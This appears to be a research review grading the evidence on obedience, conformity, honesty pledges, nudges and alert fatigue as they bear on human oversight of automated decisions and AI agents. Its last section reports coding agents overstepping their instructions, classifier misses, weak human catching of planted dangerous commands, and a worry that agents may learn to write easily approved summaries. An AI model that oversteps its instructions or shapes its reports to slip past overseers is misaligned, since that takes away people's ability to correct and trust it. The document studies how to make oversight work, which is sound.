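| First version, in which the learner does not cry out | 26 of 40 |
| The experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| The participant chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

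Almost nobody gave the maximum shock when free to choose, so the orders mattered. People also found it much easier to stop when someone else objected. The first row is the most worrying result for oversight, because a reviewer who only passes a decision along is in a similar position to the person reading out the questions. But the comparisons are rough, because each version had only 20 or 40 participants and Milgram often changed the set-up between versions without varying one factor systematically.

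Ethics rules now prevent researchers from repeating the full procedure, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, when participants first heard the learner protest. In the version he copied, 33 of Milgram's 40 participants (82.5%) had gone past that point, and 26 of those 33 (79%) had continued to the end. In Burger's main condition, 70% were willing to go on after the protest. If 79% of them had also continued to the end, about 55% of all participants would have given the maximum shock. That estimate assumes that people today would behave after 150 volts as those 33 people did in the 1960s.

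Burger also let some participants watch another person refuse first, and those participants obeyed about as often as the rest. This conflicts with Milgram's finding that very few people continued when two others refused. One person refusing may have less influence than two, or Milgram's result may have been partly due to chance.

In *Would You Deliver an Electric Shock in 2015?*, Doliński, Grzyb and colleagues (2017) used Burger's approach with 80 people in Poland, aged 18 to 69. According to SPSP, a society of social psychologists, 90% of them pressed the last of the ten buttons.

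### What the archives show about Milgram

Historians who studied Milgram's papers and recordings found that the experiments were less tidy than he had reported, and that the experimenter often departed from the script when urging people to continue. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) describes research showing that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience, and edited his well-known film to play down the people who resisted.

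A more serious criticism is that many participants may not have believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, by Gina Perry and colleagues, reports an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant, Taketo Murata. In 18 of 23 versions, participants who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who had doubts. PsyPost's *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments casts doubts on his claims about obedience* (2019) also describes recordings of 91 conversations held right after the sessions, in which most obedient participants said they continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

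These statements are hard to interpret because someone who has just given a stranger what looked like 450 volts has a strong motive to say they never believed it. Many participants were also visibly distressed, which would be odd if they thought nobody was getting hurt. Disbelief probably explains part of the obedience, but how much is unclear.

Researchers also disagree about why people obeyed. Milgram thought they handed responsibility to the person in charge. *Engaged followership and toxic science* supports a different explanation, that people continue because they believe in the cause. In a recent analysis of 46 post-experiment interviews, 11 participants said without prompting that they had given the shocks because the experiment was important. Obedience also fell to 48% when Milgram moved the experiment from Yale to a commercial building.

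The two explanations suggest different remedies. A guarantee against reprisals can help a reviewer who is afraid of the boss. It does little for one who sincerely thinks the agency's mission is to recover as much money as possible and sees objections as an obstacle. Management needs to tell that reviewer that catching wrongful decisions is part of the mission.

The finding that many people keep following an authority's orders up to the first protest deserves the grade "well replicated", although the modern replications were small. The stronger claim that most people will seriously harm someone on command deserves the grade "mixed", because obedience was low in many versions of the experiment and there are doubts about what participants believed.

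### The coached guards at Stanford

In 1971, Philip Zimbardo put 24 young men in a mock prison in a Stanford University basement and assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Some guards became abusive, and he stopped the experiment after six days. His team concluded that the guards' aggression was "a natural consequence of being in the uniform of a 'guard'". If a role alone could make people aggressive, giving reviewers a role in a harsh system might make them harsh too.

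The historian Thibault Le Texier showed in a 2018 book and a 2019 article that the researchers had coached the guards. Perry (2025) writes in *The infamous Stanford prison experiment was flawed* that this included coaching on how to dehumanise the prisoners. Lönnqvist adds that the researchers wanted the guards to create fear, boredom and a sense of powerlessness, and gave them practical instructions on blindfolds and strip searches.

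Because of the coaching, the experiment cannot support its main claim. Zimbardo needed to show that guards become cruel without being told to, but he had no comparison group of uniformed guards without coaching. The guards' behaviour could therefore have come from the role, the instructions, their own personalities or a wish to help the researchers. In the later BBC Prison Study, nobody coached the guards, and they did not establish a harsh regime. That study differed from Zimbardo's in other ways, so it does not prove that roles have no effect.

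A replication grade would be misleading here, because the original experiment never properly tested the claim. Nobody should base an oversight rule on it.

### Asch's lines

Asch's experiments from the 1950s have the strongest record of the three. He asked people which of three lines was as long as a reference line. Each participant sat in a group of actors, who sometimes all gave the same wrong answer before the participant spoke. About three quarters of participants went along with the group at least once, but only 36.8% of participants' answers in these trials were wrong.

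Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment in Switzerland with five actors per group and 202 participants in the final analysis. Participants gave wrong answers in 33% of the trials in which the group was wrong, with rates ranging from 10% to 47% between trials. No control group judged the same lines alone, so some errors on the harder lines may have been honest mistakes. An earlier meta-analysis of 44 close repeats found an average of 25%. This kind of conformity therefore gets the grade "well replicated".

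Franzen and Mader offered half of the participants one Swiss franc for each correct answer, which reduced the error rate to 25%. Some of the conformity was apparently politeness that people dropped when they were paid to be accurate. However, in a 1996 experiment with 90 participants, money reduced conformity only when the task was easy, and increased it when the task was hard. This makes sense if people who are unsure treat the group's answer as evidence. A bonus for accuracy might therefore encourage reviewers to object to obvious errors but lead them to copy colleagues on difficult cases.

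The group also influenced opinions. When the actors said trade unions should have more power, 72% of participants agreed, compared with 29% when the actors said they should not. Across five political questions, the average difference was 38 percentage points. Many decisions that reviewers check, such as whether a post is hateful, have no answer as clear as the length of a line.

All the participants were students among strangers, and nobody would have punished them for disagreeing. Reviewers work with people who can affect their careers, which could make the pressure to agree stronger. But they may also know their colleagues well enough to disagree comfortably.

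### Do people obey machines?

An AI system usually recommends something, whereas Milgram's experimenter gave orders. The nearest test of whether his results extend to machines is *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023). Forty people in Poland went through a shortened version of the procedure, with either a professor or a humanoid robot giving the orders. In both groups, 18 of 20 pressed all ten buttons. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that the two who refused the professor stopped at buttons 7 and 9, and the two who refused the robot both stopped at button 8.

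The identical results are less conclusive than they look. With 20 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of almost 20 percentage points. And because nearly everyone obeyed, there was little room for the robot to get more obedience than the professor. Participants may also have been obeying the people at the university who had put the robot in charge, rather than the robot itself.

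Vice's *A Robot Made Me Do It* describes an older University of Manitoba study in which a man in a lab coat got 86% of participants to keep working on a dull task, while a knee-high robot with a high-pitched voice got only 46% to continue. The task, robot and country differed from those in the newer study, so the two do not directly contradict each other. The claim that people obey robots as readily as they obey people gets the grade "mixed". It is also untested in oversight work, where reviewers are more likely to see a score on a screen than to receive commands from a humanoid robot.

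Asch's procedure may become more relevant as organisations use several AI agents together. A reviewer who sees four agents give the same answer faces a unanimous group. Some of the pressure in Asch's experiments came from not wanting to look foolish in front of other people, and software should create less of this pressure. But a reviewer could still take the agreement as strong evidence, even if all four agents run on the same model and make the same mistakes.

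Few oversight proposals seem to rely on this research. The EDPS guidance does not cite Milgram, the prison experiment or Asch, so the flaws in those experiments do little to weaken it. Better evidence is available from workplaces.

### Fairness and company interests

The 1,400 professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending worked in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Some received no AI recommendations, while others received them from a system designed to reduce bias or from one that was not. According to EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), participants were just as likely to follow the unfair system as the fair one. The fair system reduced gender bias in their decisions, but their own prejudices still influenced what they decided.

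EDPS treats this as a sign that employees are reluctant to go against their organisation's goals, but the experiment is weak evidence for that. Discrimination often shows up only across many decisions, so a participant who looks at one recommendation at a time may not be able to tell that the system is unfair. People who do not notice a problem are not staying silent out of reluctance, and more authority would not help them.

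The evidence about company interests comes from another part of the project. EU Policy Lab reports that professionals in interviews and workshops often put those interests ahead of fairness. This shows how they see their job, but it does not measure how often they would approve an output they knew to be unfair. They also lacked clear guidelines on when to override the AI, and some might have been willing to object if they had known their employer wanted them to.

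Elsewhere, reviewers have used their authority well, as the staff of the child-abuse hotline discussed earlier did when the tool's risk scores were wrong.

### Job seekers in Poland

From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories based on data such as their age, education and work history. The category determined how much support they received. Advisers were supposed to check the result and had the authority to change it.

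EDPS writes that, in practice, some local managers discouraged or even prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The managers were under pressure too, so telling the advisers they were free to object would not have removed the cause. Protection against reprisals has to cover the manager who allows an override as well as the person who makes it.

Limited authority was only one of the problems. Advisers also had too many cases, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to change a category, and the way the system presented its results made them hard to assess. EDPS does not say how much each problem contributed. Even if managers had permitted every change, an adviser with ten minutes and no explanation of the result might still have approved most of the system's results.

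Sometimes the people asked to provide oversight have no authority. When the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but however courageous its members were, they had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

### Robodebt

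Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, shows how reviewers can have formal authority but little reason to use it. The system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax office data, and staff were responsible for checking the resulting debt notices. EDPS describes them as having the power and understanding to override the system. But the targets mentioned earlier rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed notices without properly reviewing them.

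The system often spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which was a central flaw. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would make it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when they had truthfully reported no income, so the system could calculate a debt they did not owe.

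An employee who understood this could reject the notice, but the system would make the same mistake in the next case. Besides the power to reject individual outputs, reviewers in this position need a way to challenge the method and have it suspended. The person who receives the challenge should not have to meet the same targets.

### Incentives without obedience

Ordinary incentives are enough to explain both the Polish case and Robodebt, without a special human tendency to obey. Suppose a manager criticises a reviewer four times as harshly for wrongly rejecting an output as for wrongly approving one. A reviewer who only wants to avoid trouble should then reject an output only if it is more than 80% likely to be wrong, because at exactly 80% the expected criticism is the same either way (0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4). This reviewer will knowingly approve an output that has a 70% chance of being wrong.

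In signal detection terms, the manager has made the reviewer's criterion stricter. Training the reviewer to recognise errors would not remove their reason to stay quiet.

Removing all consequences for overrides can lead reviewers to reject too many cases. If the manager still criticises wrong approvals but never wrong rejections, the safest choice for the reviewer is to reject anything doubtful. That could deny many people benefits or loans that the system had correctly approved. A better rule would protect reviewers who had reasonable grounds to object, even if they turn out to be wrong, and judge approvals by the same standard. The more a kind of mistake harms the people affected, the more strongly the organisation should discourage it.

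The case for protecting reviewers from reprisals is strong even if every obedience experiment is flawed, because it is unreasonable to expect people to do something their employer punishes. No one has tested whether such protection makes reviewers catch more errors in oversight work. Poland's managers and Robodebt's targets suggest that a written guarantee will achieve little if promotions, workloads and performance reviews still favour approval.

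## Pledges, ethics reminders and screen colours

Reviewers need the motivation to object as well as the freedom. EDPS asks for reviewers with "fitting intentions", who try to protect the people a decision affects, and recommends "robust ethical training" to encourage this. Its checklist has one item on this, that training should include ethical decision-making, and none on the briefing's remark that display colours can lead to hasty acceptance.

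Institutions can choose ethics training that doesn't depend on priming, such as a course that works through past cases and explains which refusals were unlawful. Such a course gives reviewers knowledge, whereas a line about integrity at the top of the screen only reminds them of something they already believe.

The two EDPS documents and Article 14 of the AI Act do not require a signed declaration or a pledge of honesty, so none of the three relies on the research about signatures and moral reminders. Some reviewers have taken a pledge anyway. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2023) describes an oath that the Netherlands introduced in 2015 for all financial-sector employees, who promise to put the interests of clients and society above their own. The oath would cover a loan officer who checks automated credit scores.

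### Signing at the top of the form

People usually sign a form at the end, after filling it in. In 2012, five researchers reported that people were more honest if they signed at the top, supposedly because this made them think about ethics before they had a chance to lie. In two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, people reported their earnings from a puzzle task on a mock tax form, and those who signed first exaggerated less. A field experiment with 13,488 car insurance customers seemed to confirm the result, and governments began to try the idea.

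*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reported six new experiments with 5,794 people. All five of the original researchers were on the team. The two original laboratory effects were d = 1.05 and 0.53, but none of the six new effects exceeded 0.11 in either direction. One of the six, with 1,235 people, closely repeated the first laboratory experiment. A UK local authority that had tried the signature in both positions on its own form also found no significant difference.

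Kristal and colleagues also published the insurance data and pointed out an odd difference of about 15,000 miles between the two groups' odometer readings before the experiment began. In 2021 Data Colada, a blog on which behavioural scientists check published research, examined the file with a group of anonymous researchers. The distances that customers had supposedly driven were spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with none higher. In real data, most people drive a moderate distance and a few drive a great deal. Customers also never seemed to round their new readings, and half of the older readings were in a different font and were near-copies of the other half.

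Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who had. The journal retracted the paper that year, and its notice cited the blog's evidence, according to Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*. Data Colada later questioned the data from the first laboratory experiment too, in *Clusterfake*.

The claim that signing first makes people more honest gets the grade "failed", so an agency should expect no benefit from moving the line "I have reviewed this case" from the bottom of the screen to the top.

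A signature can still matter if it makes someone answerable for the decision. In a 2000 experiment, Skitka and colleagues found less automation bias among people who expected to have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability can work without priming because it gives people an ordinary reason to check more carefully.

But a signature can also put the blame on the wrong person. The EDPS cites Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest person absorbs the blame for a system's failure much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. If a reviewer has 30 seconds per case, making them legally responsible for every approval won't give them time to read the file. It might make them reject more cases or look for another job.

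### Recalling the Ten Commandments

A 2008 study by Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely is the best-known evidence that moral reminders reduce cheating. The 229 participants searched a series of grids for numbers that added up to exactly 10, and two of them, chosen at random, would receive $10 for each grid they reported solving. Some participants kept their worksheets, so they could exaggerate without anyone finding out. Among these, people who had first tried to recall ten books from high school claimed 4.22 grids on average, and people who had first tried to recall the Ten Commandments claimed 2.77. Among participants who could not cheat, both the books group and the Commandments group solved about 3.1.

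Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, using a plan the original researchers had approved. The main analysis covered 19 laboratories and 4,674 people. Among participants who could cheat, those who recalled the Ten Commandments claimed 0.11 more grids than the others, with a range of uncertainty from −0.09 to 0.31. The data therefore rule out a reduction of more than about a tenth of a grid, whereas the original reduction was almost one and a half grids. Retraction Watch reports that in 2024 the journal added an expression of concern about whether the 2008 results can be replicated.

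The claim that a brief moral reminder reduces cheating gets the grade "failed". The claim had been influential, and Verschuere and colleagues note that researchers used the 2008 study to support policy recommendations to President Obama.

Even a reliable effect would have been of limited use in oversight. Participants in these experiments could lie for money, but a reviewer who overlooks a wrongful refusal usually isn't lying. Thinking about morality won't help them see the error. Honesty matters more when reviewers have to record that they checked a case, because someone with a backlog may tick the box without opening the file.

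None of this counts against ethics training that teaches people how to recognise an unfair decision and what to do about it. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's project lacked clear guidelines on when to override the AI, and a good course could provide them. But the EDPS cites no source for its recommendation, so it remains unclear whether such courses improve reviewers' decisions.

### Pledges that name the behaviour

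A pledge goes further than a reminder because people state what they will do. Janis Zickfeld and colleagues tested 21 pledges in an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour*. According to Scientific American's *Making a Pledge Can Encourage Honest Behavior—If the Wording Is Right*, 21,506 people in the US and UK earned money by sorting numbers, declared their income and paid 35% of it in tax. They could lie without penalty, but they knew the tax would go to the Red Cross. A control group of 953 people made no pledge.

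People who made a pledge declared 86.2% of their income on average, compared with 82.3% in the control group. Only ten of the 21 pledges had a statistically significant effect, with gains of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The wording made a large difference, as the table shows. The two examples of pledges that failed come from *Do honesty oaths really make us behave honestly?* (Young, 2025).

| What the pledge says | Result |
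|---|---|
| Names the exact report ("when reporting my final income from the sorting task") | Largest gain, 8.5 points |
| States that misreporting is forbidden | Second-largest gain |
| Says that a report is either honest or not | Modest gain |
| Says that most people think honest reporting is right | Modest gain |
| Describes the person's character ("I am an honest person") | No significant effect |
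| Appeals to society in general ("Honesty fosters trust in society") | No significant effect |

With the best wording, 18.5% of people under-reported their income, compared with 31.3% in the control group. Each pledge was tried on nearly 1,000 people on average, so a gap of 13 points is very unlikely to be due to chance alone. But the best of 21 results is usually partly luck, so the effect will probably be smaller in a repeat.

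Unlike the cues in priming research, the pledge wordings that worked openly define what counts as a lie, which leaves less room for excuses. Pledges about character and self-image, which most resemble the Ten Commandments study in approach, had little effect.

Accounts of the experiment differ on whether timing mattered. Scientific American reports that pledges worked better immediately before the income report than at the start of the session. IESE Business School's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025) says the difference was not statistically significant. One of the researchers works at IESE, so its account is probably more reliable.

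The earlier seven studies by Zickfeld and colleagues had 7,566 participants in three countries and followed plans fixed in advance. Pledges reduced dishonesty slightly (an odds ratio of 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect). When people were also committed to a partner, for example because the two shared the rewards, the pledge had no clear effect (0.95, with a range from 0.86 to 1.06). Pledges may therefore do little when two reviewers work closely together and share the same targets.

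*Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports that when future managers could sign an oath to tell the truth, the share of dishonest messages they sent in a game fell from 56% to 41%, a result just short of the usual threshold for significance. The oath worked much better against selfish lies than against lies that benefited both sides. It may therefore work less well against false records that a case has been checked, which can suit both a hurried reviewer and a manager who wants the backlog cleared.

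The evidence that honesty pledges work is graded "mixed". Specific pledges have done well in large online experiments, but Zickfeld and colleagues describe the effects in field studies as mixed to none. Pledges are untested in oversight work.

An organisation that wants to try a pledge should ask reviewers to state what they checked, for example "I compared the income in this refusal with the applicant's payslips", rather than promise integrity. An auditor could then compare the statement with the record of which files the reviewer opened. However, the participants made their pledge only once, and a reviewer who ticks the same sentence 100 times a day may soon stop reading it.

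### Pictures of eyes and real supervision

In 2006, Melissa Bateson and colleagues put different pictures above an honesty box for drinks in a university common room. People paid almost three times as much in weeks with pictures of eyes as in weeks with pictures of flowers. This suggested that even an image of someone watching makes people behave better.

The results of later meta-analyses differ, partly because they covered different behaviour. In 2017 Stefanie Northover and colleagues published two meta-analyses and found no evidence that images of eyes make people more generous. In 2019 Keith Dear and colleagues combined 15 experiments on antisocial behaviour, with about 2,000 participants, and found that such images reduced the risk of it by 35%. The claim gets the grade "mixed", and it would be odd to base an oversight measure on it when an organisation can actually supervise people.

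The evidence for real supervision is stronger. In a large experiment with Danish taxpayers, published in 2011, Henrik Kleven and colleagues found that people declared more income after receiving letters that threatened an audit. The taxpayers had good reason to believe the threat. The letters increased the income that people reported themselves, which they could underreport, but not the income that employers or banks had already reported to the tax office.

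The camera facing the safety driver in the Tempe crash may have worked little better than a poster of eyes, because supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Real supervision of reviewers means checking a sample of their decisions and telling them what they got wrong. Airport X-ray systems do this automatically by inserting fictional threats.

### Red ink and warning colours

Most research on colour has concerned a different claim from the one EDPS makes. In 2007, Andrew Elliot and colleagues reported that people solved fewer anagrams if their participant number was written in red rather than green or black. They thought red made people afraid of failing. Timo Gnambs found only limited evidence of an effect in his 2020 meta-analysis of research on red and cognitive performance. The claim that red makes people worse at tests deserves a rating of "mixed" at best. Even if it were true, it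 wouldn't show that a colour makes people accept a decision too quickly.

The EDPS's remark is more plausible if colours carry meaning. A reviewer who sees "low risk" in green will probably take the colour to mean that all is well, as the designer intended, because people use green that way. An organisation can test how much this matters by showing the same outputs, some of them wrong, in different colours to randomly chosen reviewers.

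Colour also has a well-replicated effect on attention. People can find a single red item among green ones almost instantly, however many green ones there are. A designer can therefore use a bright colour to draw attention to an alarm or a doubtful output, and add a word or symbol for colour-blind reviewers.

However, reviewers may check the unmarked outputs less carefully. Suppose a system gets 100 outputs wrong and marks 60 of them in amber. A reviewer who catches 90% of the marked errors and 40% of the others catches 70 in total, the same number as a reviewer who catches 70% of errors on a screen without colours. The reviewer using the coloured screen would also be most likely to miss errors in the outputs that the system rated as most certain.

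### Nudges in government trials

Changing a button's colour or a form's layout is a nudge, a change in how choices are presented that leaves every option open and doesn't significantly change the incentives. In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and colleagues combined more than 400 effects of nudges and found an average of d = 0.43. The same year, Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected the data for publication bias, and the average fell to 0.04, with a range from 0 to 0.14.

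The average effect was 0.04, but effects varied so much that some nudges probably work well. The data included measures as different as reminder letters and automatic enrolment in a pension. The reanalysis shows that a designer can't assume a measure works just because it's called a nudge.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided much of the publication bias by collecting all the trials run by two large US "nudge units", teams that test such changes for governments. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges increased the intended behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos attribute much of the gap to publication bias combined with small samples.

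The claim that small changes in presentation can alter behaviour therefore gets the grade "mixed", and the government trials give a reasonable estimate of the typical effect. A gain of 1.4 percentage points can be worthwhile when it costs almost nothing, but a single agency would struggle to detect it. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and a new layout raises this to 71.4%, the agency would need roughly 17,000 known errors under each layout to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

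Measures that change how much work reviewers have to do, such as making rejection as quick as approval, are more likely to work than decorative ones. The annotation experiment described earlier supports them, and they don't depend on any theory about what reviewers notice unconsciously.

### Training against implicit bias

An institution might try to counter prejudices like those in the Joint Research Centre's experiment with implicit bias training, which is meant to weaken automatic associations, such as a link between men and leadership. Researchers usually measure these associations by how quickly people sort words or pictures into categories.

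In 2019, Patrick Forscher and colleagues combined 492 studies of procedures meant to change such measures, with 87,418 participants in total. Many of the procedures worked, but the changes were usually small (d below 0.3). The effects on behaviour were even smaller, and there was little evidence that changing someone's score changed what they did. Most of the studies measured the result only once, right after the procedure. When Calvin Lai and colleagues tested nine procedures that worked immediately, none of the effects lasted more than a few days.

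Researchers can change the scores repeatedly, so this isn't quite a failed replication. The weak point is the step from scores to behaviour, which a training course depends on. Warning reviewers about automation bias has a different premise, so these results don't show whether such warnings work.

An institution can instead hide information that reviewers don't need. The EDPS checklist recommends masking unnecessary sensitive data to protect privacy, and this can also stop a reviewer from reacting to an applicant's name or photograph. But masking doesn't always help minorities. In a French experiment with anonymous CVs, employers who had volunteered to take part became less likely to interview minority candidates, possibly because they had made allowances for weaker CVs when they could see the details that were now hidden.

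Masking also makes it harder for reviewers to notice when the system itself discriminates. Someone else who can see the hidden data has to compare how often the system rejects people from different groups.

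## Approving the actions of AI agents

A reviewer who checks a loan refusal judges one finished output. An AI agent carries out a task, such as fixing a program or booking a trip, in many steps, and it can do damage before it finishes. The person who gave it the task usually has to oversee it as well.

A coding agent works in a loop. A language model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command. Software carries out the action, and the model reads the result before it chooses the next one. A permission prompt pauses the loop, shows the user the proposed action and waits for approval.

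A single request can require an AI agent to take dozens of actions, so asking the user to approve each one produces many prompts. To fix one bug, an agent may run the tests, edit three files, install a missing package and run the tests again. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, used to ask by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. Such prompts protect users only if they still notice a dangerous action after approving many harmless ones.

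### How often users approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. In a quarter of interactive sessions, users avoid the prompts by starting with permission checks switched off.

As with the Catalan prison officials, a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they examine plans more closely than commands. But they also have more reasons to reject a plan than a command, such as preferring another approach.

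An experiment with planted dangers is more informative. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Anthropic compared their answers with those of auto mode, in which a separate AI check, called a classifier, blocks risky actions. The published totals imply the following split.

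| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Together they would have caught only six more commands than the classifier alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers had little at stake because they weren't working on their own code, and a developer who could lose a month's work might read the prompts more carefully. The article also doesn't report how often testers rejected safe commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

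Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Habituation could explain this drop. So could the low-prevalence effect, since none of the earlier prompts contained a planted danger. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

### Habituation to security warnings

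Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. The response recovers at least partly when the signal stops for a while, and, unlike with tiredness, a change in the signal can revive it. Psychologists have found habituation in many species and with many kinds of signal, so the basic effect gets the grade "well replicated". That grade doesn't cover the separate claim that habituation makes people ignore warnings they should obey.

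Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tested this with 102 students who installed apps on their own phones over three weeks. Before each download, the students saw a warning listing the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told them to refuse any app that asked for one of four risky permissions, such as selling their browsing data. Students saw about five warnings per weekday, and roughly a third of the warnings included a risky permission.

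One group in the study always saw a warning with the same appearance, and it refused 87% of the risky apps at the start but only 55% at the end. For the other group, the warning's appearance kept changing, and the refusal rate fell from 87% to 76%.

Some of the decline may have been sensible learning, because the students installed risky apps and nothing bad happened. That wouldn't explain why the decline was smaller when the warnings changed appearance, since the apps were equally harmless in both groups. In a separate experiment, the same team scanned the brains and tracked the eyes of 15 people for five days. The participants' attention to repeated warnings fell within each day and partly recovered overnight. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, an earlier scanning study from the group (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues), found that the brain's visual response dropped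 sharply by the second time people saw a warning.

A developer of agents could vary the look of prompts, but three weeks of testing is short compared with years of use. The best-known field result also comes from a single research group. Its participants were students, and a far larger share of their warnings flagged something dangerous than is likely with an agent's prompts.

### Clinical alerts

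Doctors have dealt with frequent computer alerts for much longer than people have been approving the actions of AI agents. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings. Many overrides are justified, because the doctor already knows about the risk and plans to monitor the patient.

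Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for the remaining overrides. If clinicians become habituated, they should accept a new alert less often as the months pass. If they have too many alerts to process, how often they accept one should depend on how many arrive together. The study covered 112 clinicians and more than a million reminders about care such as vaccinations.

The results supported the overload explanation. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received per patient visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The researchers did not randomise the number of reminders, so clinicians who received more may have differed in other ways. The test of new reminders covered only 46 clinicians.

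Acceptance can also stay stable for years. In *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, clinicians accepted between 60% and 66% of alerts every year from 2020 to 2024. The alert appeared only for patients whose genes affect how their bodies process certain painkillers, so clinicians probably learned something new from it.

How strongly an alert is enforced also matters. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that a hospital's system intercepted 97% of the prescriptions it flagged with mandatory alerts, 54% of those with warnings and 1% of those with reminders. The three levels covered different kinds of error, so attention alone doesn't explain the gap.

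The claim that habituation explains why people ignore workplace alerts therefore gets the grade "mixed". For agents, the safer conclusion is that software should request approval less often and avoid repeating the same request. That would help with both habituation and overload.

### Reviewing plans and finished work

Users can also oversee an agent by agreeing on a plan before it acts. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four strategies in a study of 48 people. Computer-use agents operate websites and programs much as a person would. The strategies differed in how the user and agent divided the work and in how closely the user was involved.

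Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but the choice of strategy made less difference to whether users corrected a problematic action once it was visible. Interviews and comments suggested that people stepped in when they recognised that their judgement was needed, so a "stop" button is little use to someone who doesn't realise that the agent is about to do something risky.

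Checking the finished work has a similar weakness. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A better interface may not fix this. The redesigned interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find agents' errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

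Developers also adjust how closely they watch. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, who set limits in advance, planned with the agent, monitored it as it worked and reviewed the results. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners tended to oversee an agent less closely as their confidence in it grew. That is reasonable if the agent has succeeded on similar tasks, but a long run of success on easy tasks is weak evidence that it will succeed on a harder one.

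Oversight can still help. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined manipulative web designs, such as pages that steer people towards an unwanted purchase. In 14 of 16 tasks, people fell for these designs less often when they supervised an agent than when they did the task alone.

### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people get worse at oversight the longer they do it. An agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than its user can read them, so the user begins to approve them without much checking. The user also gets less practice at the underlying work. The user's skill and awareness decline, and more errors get through.

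The idea builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people approve easily.

The position paper has no experiment of its own, so the claim is only as strong as the research it cites. Some of that research concerns automation bias. The finding that wrong automated advice misleads people is well replicated, but it shows only that reviewers make mistakes, not that reviewing makes people worse at it over time.

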